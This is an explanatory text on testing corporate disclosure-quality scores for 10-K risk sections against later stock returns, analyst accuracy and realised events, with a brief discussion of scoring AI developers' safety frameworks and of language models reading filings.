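# Testing disclosure-quality scores against what firms later do

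## What it means to validate a disclosure score

A disclosure-quality score is a number that researchers give a corporate document to show how informative it is. They either compute the score from the document or assign it after reading. Computer programs now do most of this scoring, but the practice is older. *Mobilizing Text As Data* (Bae, Hung and van Lent, 2023) traces it to studies of annual-report readability in the 1950s. A vagueness score is a disclosure-quality score that rises when a text leaves open what its author will do or has done.

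Suppose a program scores the risk sections of two firms in the same industry at 0.7 and 0.4. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the difference matters. The firm at 0.7 may be hiding something, heading for trouble, or employing more cautious lawyers. Validating the score means finding out which by comparing it with something outside the text.

### The documents and the scores

Most of the evidence comes from the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since December 2005, the 10-K has had a separate section, Item 1A, for the company's most significant risks, as required by an SEC rule called Securities Offering Reform. According to *SEC Imposes New Disclosure Requirements for 10-K and 10-Q Filings*, a bulletin from the law firm Gordon Feinblatt, many companies were already describing their risks somewhere in the report,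 so for them the new rule mostly meant moving text.

The SEC wants the risk factor section to be concise and in plain English, and it discourages companies from listing risks that any company could face, as Jones Day's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize* (2020) explains. Companies still list them, and in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, blames the fear of lawsuits, which leads firms to catalog "nearly every conceivable contingency". If he is right, firms often write generic risk sections for legal protection, and a high vagueness score may reflect only that caution.

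Four kinds of score recur in the research. Specificity measures how much a text refers to particular people, places, dates, amounts or conditions. Boilerplate is standard wording that many firms share and that reveals little about any one of them. Stickiness is the share of a document that a firm repeats unchanged from the previous year's version. Tone is the balance of favorable and unfavorable words.

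These are easy to compute on a large scale. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, measured specificity, boilerplate and stickiness in 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of firms used that year, and as sticky if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same firm's previous report. In the median report, 29 percent of the words were in boilerplate sentences and 67 percent in sticky ones. Dyer and colleagues note that they did not directly measure how useful the text was to anyone. Some repetition is appropriate, since a sentence about a factory's location, for example, should be the same every year.

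Smaller companies can also leave the risk section out of their 10-K, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed extending that exemption to every company below its top size category. This group accounts for about 81 percent of companies but only 6.5 percent of the market value in public hands, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026). If the rule is adopted, the only smaller firms a test could include would be those that chose to write a risk section, and they are unlikely to be typical.

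### Construct, convergent and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after rather than something correlated with it. A vagueness score that mostly measures sentence length has poor construct validity, even if firms that write long sentences tend to get into trouble.

One way to validate a score is to check for convergent validity, meaning agreement with other measures of the same quality. Bae and colleagues give the example of a human-rights violations score computed once from a firm's calls with investors and again from its annual report. The two scores should rise and fall together, though they can also share the same flaw because both come from the same firm's prose. Researchers can also check for discriminant validity, meaning that the score is distinct from measures of other qualities. For example, a vagueness score should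 not just measure document length.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score correlates with later outcomes. To test it, researchers need an outcome label, which is a recorded later event such as a restatement of the accounts or a fine.

Researchers often report agreement with human readers as validation. The most thorough case that Bae and colleagues describe is an audit by Baker and colleagues (2016), who had built an index of economic policy uncertainty by counting keywords in newspapers. Their auditors read more than 12,000 articles over more than 18 months, following a 65-page guide. An audit like this can show that a program classifies text much as careful people would, but not that those people are right about the world. For example, ten readers may all find a company's environmental policy vague, even though the company goes on to cut its emissions on schedule.

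Later events provide a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on a reader's impression. Jamilov and colleagues (2021) scored investor calls for talk of cybersecurity risk and matched the scores with a public database of reported cyber incidents. They also showed that the score spiked around the breaches at Target and Equifax. A jump after a breach becomes public reflects managers' talk about the breach, which supports construct validity, but the score would have to rise beforehand to count as a prediction.

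Conversely, a crude page count might predict lawsuits quite well and still be useless as a measure of vagueness. So people should agree that a score measures vagueness, and later events should show that vagueness measured this way is worth knowing about.

Hassan and Marston (2019), in *Corporate Financial Disclosure Measurement in the Empirical Accounting Literature*, reviewed 280 studies published in leading journals between 2005 and 2016 and found little testing of validity, or even of reliability (whether a repeat measurement gives the same number). Checks against an outside criterion were especially rare because, they argue, the more abstract a quality is, the harder it is to name an event that would fairly test it. They cite work by Francis and colleagues (2008), who measured voluntary disclosure in several ways, including an index, press releases and conference calls, and found that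 the measures gave inconsistent answers about how disclosure relates to earnings quality and the cost of capital. Without validation to show which measure is better, a researcher's choice of measure can determine the result.

### The standard test

The usual design takes a score from the document a firm files in year *t* and an outcome label from year *t* + 1, then estimates whether the score goes with the outcome among otherwise similar firms. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, researchers typically fit a logistic regression:

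$$\log\frac{p_{i,t+1}}{1-p_{i,t+1}} = \alpha + \beta S_{i,t} + \gamma_1 \text{Size}_{i,t} + \gamma_2 \text{Perf}_{i,t} + \delta_{j} + \tau_t$$

Here $p_{i,t+1}$ is the probability that firm $i$ has the bad outcome in the following year, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. $S_{i,t}$ is the firm's score this year. Size is usually the logarithm of total assets, and Perf is past performance, such as profit or an indicator for a loss. $\delta_j$ gives each industry $j$ its own baseline, $\tau_t$ does the same for each year, and $\alpha$ is the overall starting level. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a stock return, it replaces the log-odds on the left, with an error term added on the right.

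The validation depends on $\beta$. Suppose researchers scale the score so that one unit is one standard deviation, and estimate $\beta = 0.4$. Each extra standard deviation of vagueness then multiplies the odds of the outcome by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, so a 2 percent chance of a restatement becomes roughly 3 percent. With enough firms, an effect of this size will be statistically significant, but an investor looking at a single company may not find it very interesting.

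The controls are needed because both the scores and the outcomes vary with factors unrelated to candor, the most important being past performance. Dyer and colleagues found that firms reporting a loss wrote less specific 10-Ks, with about two fewer named particulars per 1,000 words (the median report had 51). Firms that lose money are also more likely to have bad outcomes later. Without a control for losses, a vagueness score could appear to predict trouble when it only reflected a loss already reported in the income statement.

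A test that ignored company size would tend to understate any link between vagueness and restatements. The SEC acknowledges in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the full text of its May proposal, that the smallest companies account for a disproportionate share of restatements and fraud allegations. But in the regressions that Dyer and colleagues ran, larger firms wrote slightly less specifically. Specificity also fell by about 0.74 particulars per 1,000 words each year, which adds up to nearly a full standard deviation over the 17 years of their data. A test that pooled reports from 1997 and 2012 without adjusting for the year would therefore partly measure this decline.

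Some problems remain even with controls. Hassan and Marston relay an argument from Leuz and Wysocki (2016) that management strategy determines what a firm does, how well it performs and what it discloses, and strategy does not appear in any database. Causation can also run in reverse, because managers who see a lawsuit coming may write more guardedly. This is acceptable, and perhaps even ideal, for someone who only wants a warning sign, but it prevents anyone from concluding that vague writing *causes* lawsuits. Outcome labels also record only the violations that somebody discovered.

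### Counting pairs: the AUC

A regression coefficient does not tell a reader how well a score separates bad cases from good ones. For that, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a graph that yields the same number.)

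You can calculate the AUC by hand when there are only a few firms. Here are ten invented firms in order of vagueness, three of which had a bad outcome the following year.

| Firm | Vagueness score | Bad outcome next year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | yes |
| B | 0.74 | no |
| C | 0.69 | yes |
| D | 0.62 | no |
| E | 0.58 | no |
| F | 0.51 | no |
| G | 0.47 | yes |
| H | 0.40 | no |
| I | 0.33 | no |
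| J | 0.25 | no |

Pairing each of the three bad firms with each of the seven clean ones gives 21 pairs. Firm A scores above all seven clean firms, which puts 7 pairs in the right order. C scores above every clean firm except B, for 6 more. G scores above only H, I and J, for another 3. That makes 16 correct pairs out of 21, an AUC of 0.76.

This respectable-looking AUC comes from only ten firms. There are 120 ways to distribute three bad outcomes among ten firms, and 16 of them give an AUC at least this high, so a worthless score would do at least this well about 13 percent of the time. The AUC also depends heavily on single firms. It would have been 0.62 if J had had a bad outcome instead of G.

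### Why a good AUC can still mean mostly false alarms

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, how often the outcome occurs in the whole group. This makes it convenient for comparing scores across studies but quite misleading for anyone who wants to act on a score.

Take 10,000 firms, of which 1 percent, or 100, will have the bad outcome. Let the score have an AUC of 0.80, and assume that scores among the bad firms and among the clean firms follow bell curves of equal width. An analyst who sets the cutoff so that it flags 10 percent of clean firms will catch about 46 percent of the bad ones. That comes to 46 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so more than 95 percent of the flagged firms did nothing wrong. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

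$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, TPR the share of bad firms flagged and FPR the share of clean firms flagged. When $\pi$ is 0.01, the clean firms outnumber the bad by 99 to 1, and even a small error rate among them swamps everything else.

With a better score, one with an AUC of 0.90, the analyst catches 70 of the 100 bad firms while still flagging 10 percent of clean firms, but about 93 percent of the alarms are still false. A stricter cutoff for the original score, flagging only 1 percent of clean firms, gives 13 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and misses the other 87 bad firms.

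The score could still help a regulator decide whose files to open first, because in the first case a flagged firm is more than four times as likely as the average firm to have the bad outcome. It would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. How a study drew its sample also matters. Researchers who study rare events often pair each bad firm with one clean firm, which raises the base rate to 50 percent. In such a sample, 82 percent of the firms flagged by the same score at the same cutoff would have the bad outcome, but that figure doesn't measure how the score would do among all firms.

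### Informing, predicting and being honest

Studies that try to validate disclosure scores often merge three questions: whether the text informs its readers, whether the score predicts what happens next, and whether the text is honest.

A text informs if its readers change their beliefs. The natural evidence is a reaction, such as a move in the stock price or a revision by analysts. Some researchers have used market data as the measure of disclosure quality itself. Rogers (2008), for instance, used changes in liquidity, the ease of trading a share. Hassan and Marston object that market measures also reflect the firm's own fundamentals and what analysts and the press have published. Moreover, a reaction shows only that readers responded, and the text may have misled them.

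A disclosure score can predict what a firm later does even if nobody reads the disclosure. For example, vagueness might predict trouble because vague texts tell investors so little. A score that measures vagueness would then predict well, even though the highest-scoring documents informed nobody.

Whether a disclosure is honest depends on what the writer knew at the time. Suppose a manufacturer's 10-K warns that the loss of a key supplier "could" halt production, when the supplier has already shut down. The share price may fall on the warning, which suggests that investors learned something from it. Production does halt, so the warning also looks like a good prediction. It is still deceptive, because it presents as a possibility something that management knew had happened. Conversely, a firm can sincerely and specifically describe the risks it can see, and then be ruined by one it couldn't.

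Bae and colleagues think researchers can adjust for strategic writing by managers if they control for past performance (a firm with bad results has more reason to make them look better) and for how positive the text is overall. Their "preliminary answer" is that these adjustments reduce the danger of deception enough to justify using the data. That seems reasonable for studying large numbers of firms. The adjustments help much less in judging whether a particular document is honest, because past results are public and honesty depends on what managers knew privately. Settling that question requires internal records, testimony, or a documented event that predates the text and contradicts it.

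### The safety frameworks of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which can be scored in a similar way. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It typically names certain capability levels, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and commits the developer to particular safeguards once a model reaches one. Some commitments specify a test and a consequence, while others promise "appropriate" measures and leave the rest to judgment. Researchers can score that difference, but a score validated on 10-Ks would not automatically be valid for safety frameworks, since, as Hassan and Marston point out, a measure that is valid in one context may be invalid in another. Also, only about a dozen developers have such frameworks,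 while thousands of companies file 10-Ks. Frameworks are easier to test in one respect, though, because they set out what the company itself will do, and its later conduct can contradict that, whereas a risk section mostly lists things that might happen to the company.

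## Stock prices as the test: reactions at filing and returns afterwards

Share prices are a convenient outcome for testing a disclosure score because every listed firm has one on every trading day, and the data don't depend on anyone discovering a violation or bringing a case. Some researchers measure how far the price moves in the few days around a filing, and take a large move as a sign that investors learned something from the document. Others measure returns over the following months. Both groups have found that the text of 10-Ks matters for share prices, but they disagree about whether investors notice it at the time of filing.

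### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share price movement comes from one event by subtracting the movement that would probably have happened anyway. Here the event is the filing of a 10-K, and the filing date is day 0.

The researcher starts with the expected return. This takes an estimate, from other days, of how the firm's shares usually move with the rest of the market. A common choice is the three-factor model of the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French:

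$$E[R_{i,d}] = r_d + b_i\,\text{MKT}_d + s_i\,\text{SMB}_d + h_i\,\text{HML}_d$$

Here $r_d$ is the risk-free interest rate on day $d$, and MKT is the whole market's return minus that rate. SMB is the return on small companies minus the return on big ones, and HML is the return on companies whose stock is cheap relative to book value minus the return on those whose stock is expensive. The coefficients $b_i$, $s_i$ and $h_i$ measure how strongly firm $i$'s return usually moves with MKT, SMB and HML, respectively.

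The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding it up over a short window, typically from the day before the filing to the day after, gives the cumulative abnormal return:

$$\text{CAR}_i = \sum_{d=-1}^{+1} \left(R_{i,d} - E[R_{i,d}]\right)$$

Suppose the market rises 1 percent over the three days, and a firm's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The expected return, ignoring the other terms, is 1.2 percent. If the shares fall 2.3 percent, the cumulative abnormal return is −3.5 percent. The window is short because every extra day adds more unrelated news. It includes the day before the filing to capture leaks, and the day after to capture the reaction to reports filed after the market closes.

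To judge whether a document was informative, researchers usually use the absolute value of the return, here 3.5 percent. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) explain why in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, using a model by Heinle and Smith (2015). Precise information about a firm's risks removes some uncertainty, which should raise the price, but it may also reveal that the risks are larger than investors thought, which should lower it. If one firm's shares rise 3 percent on such news and another's fall 3 percent, the average signed return is zero, even though investors in both firms learned something.

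Trading volume is the usual second measure. A price can stay the same while optimists buy from pessimists, so volume reflects disagreement that the price does not show. Hope and colleagues take average daily volume in the three-day window, subtract the average from 60 to 11 days before the filing, and divide the difference by that earlier average.

A volatile share has large absolute returns over any three days, even when the firm files nothing, so any score that happens to be higher for volatile firms will seem informative. A 10-K is also a long document released all at once, usually after the firm has announced its earnings. The price responds to the whole document, and only statistical controls can tie part of that response to the risk section.

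### Specific risk sections and the reaction at filing

Hope and colleagues applied this design to a score they call Specificity, which is the number of specific details in the risk section divided by the number of words, excluding common words such as "the". A language-processing program finds the details, which are names of people, places and organizations, as well as percentages, sums of money, times and dates. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" contains two, China and Microsoft, while "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" contains none. The average risk section had about five per 100 words.

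They first checked the score against human readers. Accounting students rated risk sections from 1 to 5, and across 94 ratings the correlation with the program's score was 0.51. The instructions gave the students sample sentences that earned more points as names and figures were added. The sentence worth 5 differed from the one worth 4 only in stating a share of profit. Students who followed the examples were therefore doing roughly what the program does, so the correlation is weak evidence that either of them measures how informative a text is.

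The main test used 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. Over those years, risk sections grew from about 4,200 words to about 6,050, while Specificity fell from 5.57 to 5.22 percent because firms added words faster than they added specific details. Hope and colleagues regressed the absolute three-day return on Specificity and 21 other variables. These included the specificity of the rest of the report, the number of risk-related words, readability, length, firm size, past losses, the previous year's volatility and the price reaction to the earnings announcement. They also gave each industry and year its own baseline.

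The coefficient on Specificity was 0.0267, significant at the 5 percent level. Its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a firm one standard deviation more specific than another had an absolute return about 0.08 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 4 percent. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a further change in market value of about $800,000, up or down. Abnormal trading volume was about 2 percent higher, though that estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level.

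An effect this small could easily come from some other trait of firms that write specifically. Hope and colleagues therefore tested each firm's 2006 Specificity against price reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required a risk section. If Specificity stood in for a lasting trait, it should have "predicted" those earlier reactions too. The coefficient was 0.0115 and not significant, and they conclude that the main result is not an artifact. But this test used only 4,158 observations and was much less precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +15 basis points per standard deviation, which includes the main result of 8 basis points, so the test doesn't rule out a lasting trait. A second check is more reassuring. They compared changes in Specificity with changes in the reaction, which removes anything constant about a firm, and the relationship was still positive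 and significant.

When Hope and colleagues split the particulars by type, quantities had a significant effect, strongest for money and dates, but names of people, places and organizations did not, so investors may care more about figures than about specificity in general. The score's effect appeared only among firms with no recorded spending on research and development. Among the 6,045 observations with such spending, the coefficient was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Hope and colleagues use research spending as a sign that a firm has secrets to protect from competitors, and firms that spent more on it also wrote less specifically. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for trading volume but not for returns, so the evidence that the groups differ is only suggestive.

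They also assume that firms can withhold particulars but can't supply false ones. This matters for anyone interested in honesty, because a firm that invented its figures would get a high Specificity score, and its share price might well react to those figures.

### A test with analysts

The second test in the same paper is whether specific text helps professionals judge risk. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its stock analysts to give three valuations for the coming year: a base case, an optimistic "bull" case and a pessimistic "bear" case. The spread, which is the gap between bull and bear as a share of the base case, averaged 63 percent. An analyst who understands a firm's risks should give a wider spread when the eventual price is more likely to land far from the base case.

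Hope and colleagues collected these valuations by hand for firms in the top and bottom fifths of Specificity, which gave 627 observations. Leaving out the controls, the result was

$$|\text{Miss}| = a + (0.052 + 0.112\,H)\times\text{Spread} + cH$$

where Miss is the difference between the actual return and the return implied by the base case, and $H$ is 1 for firms in the top fifth and 0 for those in the bottom fifth. When an analyst's spread was ten points wider, the miss was on average about 1.6 points larger for firms with specific text. For firms with generic text it was about 0.5 points larger, which is not distinguishable from zero. So the analysts' sense of which firms were uncertain was worth something only where the risk section was specific.

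This comes closer to validation than the price reaction does, because it measures how well readers anticipated a later event. However, the sample is small and comes from a single bank. Firms with more predictable businesses may also be easier both to describe specifically and to value accurately, and the controls can only partly account for that.

### Risk text and perceived risk

Hope and colleagues summarize two studies that tested the amount of risk text instead of its specificity. Campbell and colleagues (2014) counted risk-related words in the risk section, using a dictionary they had built. Firms with more of these words later had shares that were more volatile and more sensitive to the overall market, even after controlling for past volatility and sensitivity. Kravet and Muslu (2013) measured the change from one year's 10-K to the next in the number of sentences containing words about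 uncertainty. Firms that added such sentences had more volatile shares afterwards and heavier trading in the three days around the filing.

Later volatility doesn't show whether investors learned anything from the report. They may have read the longer risk section and decided that the firm was riskier, or the firm may have been getting riskier anyway, with managers describing the change and ordinary news later moving the share price. In the second case, the text predicted the volatility without informing investors. The extra trading at filing that Kravet and Muslu found is better evidence that people responded to the report.

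Neither study shows that longer risk sections are better, since a firm can add risk words by listing every possible hazard. Hope and colleagues did find a connection between amount and quality when they reran the Campbell test with signed returns. The link between more risk words and a lower return at filing was stronger for firms whose text was specific, though only just significant (a *t*-statistic of 1.96, where the usual threshold is about 2).

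Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021), in *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, use the variance risk premium, an outcome that reflects uncertainty more directly. This premium is roughly what investors pay in the options market for protection against unexpectedly large price swings. They compare it with the individual risk factors that a firm adds to or deletes from its 10-K, a finer measure than a word count because it isolates what changed.

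The age of the evidence is also a concern. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang note that the SEC and academics disagree about how effective the risk section is, and that most academic evidence uses data from before the financial crisis. One possible explanation they consider is that the section's informativeness has changed since then. Firms had little old text to repeat in the first years of the requirement, so a reaction measured in 2006 may not describe a risk section that has been through fifteen annual revisions. Brown and Tucker (2011) studied another part of the 10-K, the section in which managers discuss the year's results, and found that price responses to changes in it had weakened over time. They took this to suggest that the section had become less useful.

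### Changed text and later returns

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) agree that investors barely react to changed text when a report comes out, but argue that the changes are informative and investors miss them.

Their score measures how similar a firm's report is to its own report from a year earlier, so it is close to what the previous section called stickiness. They computed it for annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014, about 345,000 documents in all, and compared each quarterly report with the one for the same quarter of the previous year. They used four measures. Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in the two texts:

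$$\text{Cosine} = \frac{\sum_w n_{1w}\,n_{2w}}{\sqrt{\sum_w n_{1w}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w n_{2w}^2}}$$

where $n_{1w}$ and $n_{2w}$ are the number of times word $w$ appears in each. Jaccard similarity ignores frequency and divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number that appear in either. The minimum edit measure depends on how many insertions and deletions it takes to turn one text into the other. The "simple" measure counts the words that a tool like Microsoft Word's Track Changes would mark, relative to the length of the documents.

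The first and last rows below are from Cohen and colleagues. The middle row is an addition that reverses the meaning of the original sentence, "We expect demand to increase".

| New sentence | Cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| We expect worldwide demand to increase | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| We expect demand to decrease | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| We expect weakness in sales | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The measures don't account for meaning. A forecast of falling demand gets a much higher similarity score when the firm keeps its old sentence than when it writes a new one. The measures also agree poorly with each other, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the cosine and simple scores.

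To test the scores, Cohen and colleagues simulated an investment strategy. Each month they sorted firms into fifths by similarity, using cutoffs from earlier reports so that a real investor could have done the same. Each firm entered the portfolio for its fifth the month after its report came out and stayed for three months. The strategy bought the fifth of firms that had changed their text least and sold short the fifth that had changed it most. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. They then measured the strategy's alpha, the part of its return that market-wide factors don't explain.

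The table gives the monthly alpha after adjusting for the three factors in the event-study model, plus momentum and liquidity. Equal weighting counts every firm the same, while value weighting counts firms in proportion to their market value. The last two columns give *t*-statistics for the same strategy when it uses only changes in the risk section.

| Similarity measure | Whole report, equal weights (basis points) | Whole report, value weights (basis points) | Risk section, equal weights (*t*) | Risk section, value weights (*t*) |
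|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 32 | 34 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Jaccard | 42 | 46 | 2.76 | 2.57 |
| Minimum edit | 45 | 37 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Simple | 27 | 51 | 2.12 | 1.04 |

The whole-report results are fairly solid. All eight are significant at the 5 percent level and range from 3 to 6 percent a year. They held when Cohen and colleagues dropped years with mergers or similar events, compared firms only within the same industry, and controlled for document length and tone. The strategy would have been practical, since the firms it sold short were larger on average than the firms it bought, and their shares cost no more to borrow.

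The headline figure in *Lazy Prices* is much bigger, at 188 basis points a month, or over 22 percent a year. It comes from one version of the strategy, using the risk section, Jaccard similarity, equal weights and the five-factor adjustment. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 320 basis points. Cohen and colleagues report 24 estimates for the risk section, using different similarity measures, weightings and adjustments, and only half are significant at the 5 percent level. They call the results by section "suggestive but not definitive". Anyone citing the paper as evidence that risk text is informative should probably rely on the whole-report figures and treat 188 as the top of a wide range.

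The data end in 2014, so they can't show whether the returns continued after publication. If investors now run programs that compare each report with the last one, the price should adjust on the day of filing and the later returns should shrink. The strategy would then be less profitable, even though the text was just as informative. This makes share prices an awkward measure of how informative a text is, because they also depend on how closely people read it.

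### Why nobody seemed to react

Cohen and colleagues detected no price movement in the days around the filing, even for the firms that had changed their reports the most. Those firms' losses built up over the following six months and did not reverse.

Their leading example is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. Its 10-K for 2009, filed on February 23, 2010, mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration 48 times, up from 28 the year before, and its Colleague infusion pump 79 times, up from 28. Baxter had previously warned of possible "additional charges" over the pump, and now warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not react. In late April, the *New York Times* reported that the agency was tightening its oversight of such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more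 than 20 percent in the two weeks around those articles.

Baxter was picked with hindsight, so it isn't evidence of how often a rewritten warning comes before trouble, but it illustrates how differently two scores can rate the same sentence. The added words contain no name, date or figure, so they would slightly lower the report's Specificity, even though the new warning is plainly more alarming than the old one.

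Cohen and colleagues attribute the delay to inattention and offer two kinds of evidence. The first comes from SEC download logs, which show which users fetched both this year's report and last year's, presumably to compare them. For firms with more such readers, the later returns were smaller (significantly so for two of the four similarity measures), and prices reacted somewhat at filing. The second comes from firms whose reports contained explicit comparisons with earlier results, in phrases such as "compared to last year". The strategy earned an insignificant 9 basis points a month among those firms and 53 among the rest, which fits the idea that investors respond to a change once somebody points it out.

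The later returns were also in line with how the firms went on to perform. Firms that changed their text more had lower profits and sales two quarters later and more often fell short of earnings expectations. There was some evidence that they also went bankrupt more often.

### Two tests that can disagree

A missing price reaction at filing may mean that the document contained nothing new or that hardly anyone read it. The second explanation is plausible, since Cohen and colleagues cite a count by Loughran and McDonald (2017) in which investors downloaded the average firm's annual report from the SEC's site only 28.4 times right after its filing. On the evidence in *Lazy Prices*, a researcher who used an event study to validate a score for changed text and found no reaction would be wrong to conclude, much as Brown and Tucker did, that the changes were uninformative.

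*Lazy Prices* does conflict with Hope and colleagues, but less than it first appears. It scores how much a report has changed, while Hope and colleagues score how specific it is, and a report can be specific every year without changing much. Hope and colleagues also use absolute returns, whereas *Lazy Prices* finds a flat reaction at filing by averaging signed returns, in which rises and falls can cancel. Some investors may therefore have reacted to changed reports without moving the average. Cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone and the firms whose reports changed most had clearly negative later returns. The reaction Hope and colleagues find, 8 basis points, is small enough that both papers are consistent with investors missing most of what a 10-K contains.

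In the equal-weighted portfolios, the firms whose 10-Ks repeated the most text from the previous year earned 21 to 30 basis points a month more than the five factors predict. This is a problem for using later returns to measure disclosure quality, because the reports with the most repetition would rank as the best, while regulators and researchers usually treat repeated text as a sign of poor disclosure.

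A more plausible explanation is that firms with nothing to report have no reason to rewrite. Their text changes little because their business is steady, and the market-wide factors don't fully account for how well steady businesses do. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a legal reason for the pattern. Shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a firm left out, so managers have more reason to add warnings than good news. Heavy edits are therefore more likely to reflect managers' worries.

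But a firm that is hiding trouble would also leave its text unchanged. It would get the same score as the steady firms and be placed in the same portfolio. Because most firms in that portfolio really are steady, the concealment would hardly affect the average return. A similarity score can therefore predict returns quite well while giving the same value to a candid firm with no news and a dishonest firm with plenty of news. Predicting returns does not by itself show that a score measures quality. A researcher also needs a reason to expect the relationship to run in a particular direction, and should ideally write it down before looking at the returns.

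### How investors respond to specific text

Experiments can separate effects that are combined in share prices, because the researcher writes the text and can change one feature at a time. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, published in *Management Science*, reports experiments that varied how specific a risk disclosure was and whether it dealt with the risk's causes or its consequences.

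A disclosure about causes might say that a firm's only chip supplier has a single plant, which is in an earthquake zone and closed twice last year. One about consequences might say that a closure would cost the firm $40 million a week. Both would score well on Specificity, but in the experiments, specific detail about causes made people more willing to invest, while specific detail about consequences made them less willing. The proposed explanation is that details about causes make people feel they could work out the risk with enough information, while details about consequences weaken that feeling.

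This supports using absolute returns, because signed reactions to the two kinds of text would tend to cancel out when averaged. It also reveals a weakness in Specificity as a score. A firm can raise its score by describing causes in detail, which reassures investors, while staying vague about how much money it stands to lose. A validated score for risk text should probably count detail about causes separately from detail about potential losses.

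### Language models as readers

Language models can now read company filings, and researchers have begun to test the models' scores against share prices. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the managers' discussion section from 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. Each model scored each filing from −1 to 1 based on the abnormal return it predicted. The researchers then ranked same-day filings by score and by actual return, and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

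When given only the text, all 13 models produced scores with a positive average correlation with returns on the day of the filing, from 0.025 to 0.071. Even the best figure is small, since a rank correlation of 0.07 means that, of two filings from the same day, the one with the higher score has the higher return roughly 52 times in 100. It is still better than the result for a traditional count of positive and negative words, which reached 0.019, or 0.026 when counting changes since the previous quarter.

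A model might do well on old filings only because its training data included what happened to the company next. To check, Wang and colleagues removed company names, ticker symbols, dates and years from the text they gave to one of the stronger models. The model's correlation fell from 0.071 to 0.062, so most of the signal did not depend on those identifiers. But the other numbers stayed in, and a model could in principle recognize a company from its accounts.

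Wang and colleagues also ran the models without text, giving them only the firm's rank on measures such as revenue, profit and debt among companies that filed on the same day. Ten of the 13 models did better with these ranks than with the managers' discussion. Combining the two usually helped, which suggests that the discussion contains some information that the ranks don't, but not much.

The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may well find more. More importantly, Wang and colleagues asked the models to forecast the return rather than judge how vague or specific the writing is. A very specific account of a bad quarter should get a low score from these models. To validate a vagueness score against returns, a researcher would have to ask the model to rate vagueness first, and then compare its ratings with absolute returns or volume, for the reasons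 given above.

### Companies without a share price

These tests are of little use for developers of AI models. Most have had no publicly traded shares. Others, such as Google and Meta, are so large that only an extraordinary safety framework would visibly move the share price. Developers can also publish a framework on any day, including the day they release a new model, so it is hard to separate the market's reaction to the framework from its reaction to other news.

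Even if every AI developer were publicly listed, there would be too few of them to detect an effect as small as the 8 basis points that Hope and colleagues found. Their estimate had a standard error of about 3.4 basis points because they had nearly 15,000 reports. With a dozen developers and ten documents each, the standard error would be around 38 basis points if the data were equally noisy. AI developers also spend heavily on research, and Hope and colleagues found no effect among firms with research spending.

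Stock prices are also an imperfect measure of whether firms keep their safety commitments, because investors care about a broken commitment to the extent that it costs the company money. If a developer skips a promised test and releases its model sooner, its share price may rise.

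## Whether the disclosed risks came true

Researchers can test whether a risk disclosure was a good warning by checking whether the risk later occurred. They choose a risk that the firm named, define what would count as its occurrence, set a deadline, and look for the event. This test doesn't rely on share prices, which depend on how investors interpret the disclosure.

Defining when a disclosed risk has come true takes the most care. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether DraftKings, a sports-betting company, would disclose by June 30, 2025 that a state ban had ended all its sports betting or online gaming in any state where it was active on November 8, 2024. The November date determines which states count, and requiring a ban excludes states the company left for commercial reasons.

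Checking whether one disclosed risk came true tells researchers little about the disclosure, because a firm that says it "could" lose a market isn't wrong if the loss never happens. Researchers need to check many disclosed risks and compare the firms that named them with firms that did not. Suppose 10 percent of firms that warn of a factory fire have one within a year. The warning was informative if only 2 percent of the other firms have a fire in that time, but not if 10 percent do.

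### Disclosed cyber risks and later attacks

Most of this research is about cyberattacks, which threaten nearly every firm and which journalists and consumer groups keep track of.

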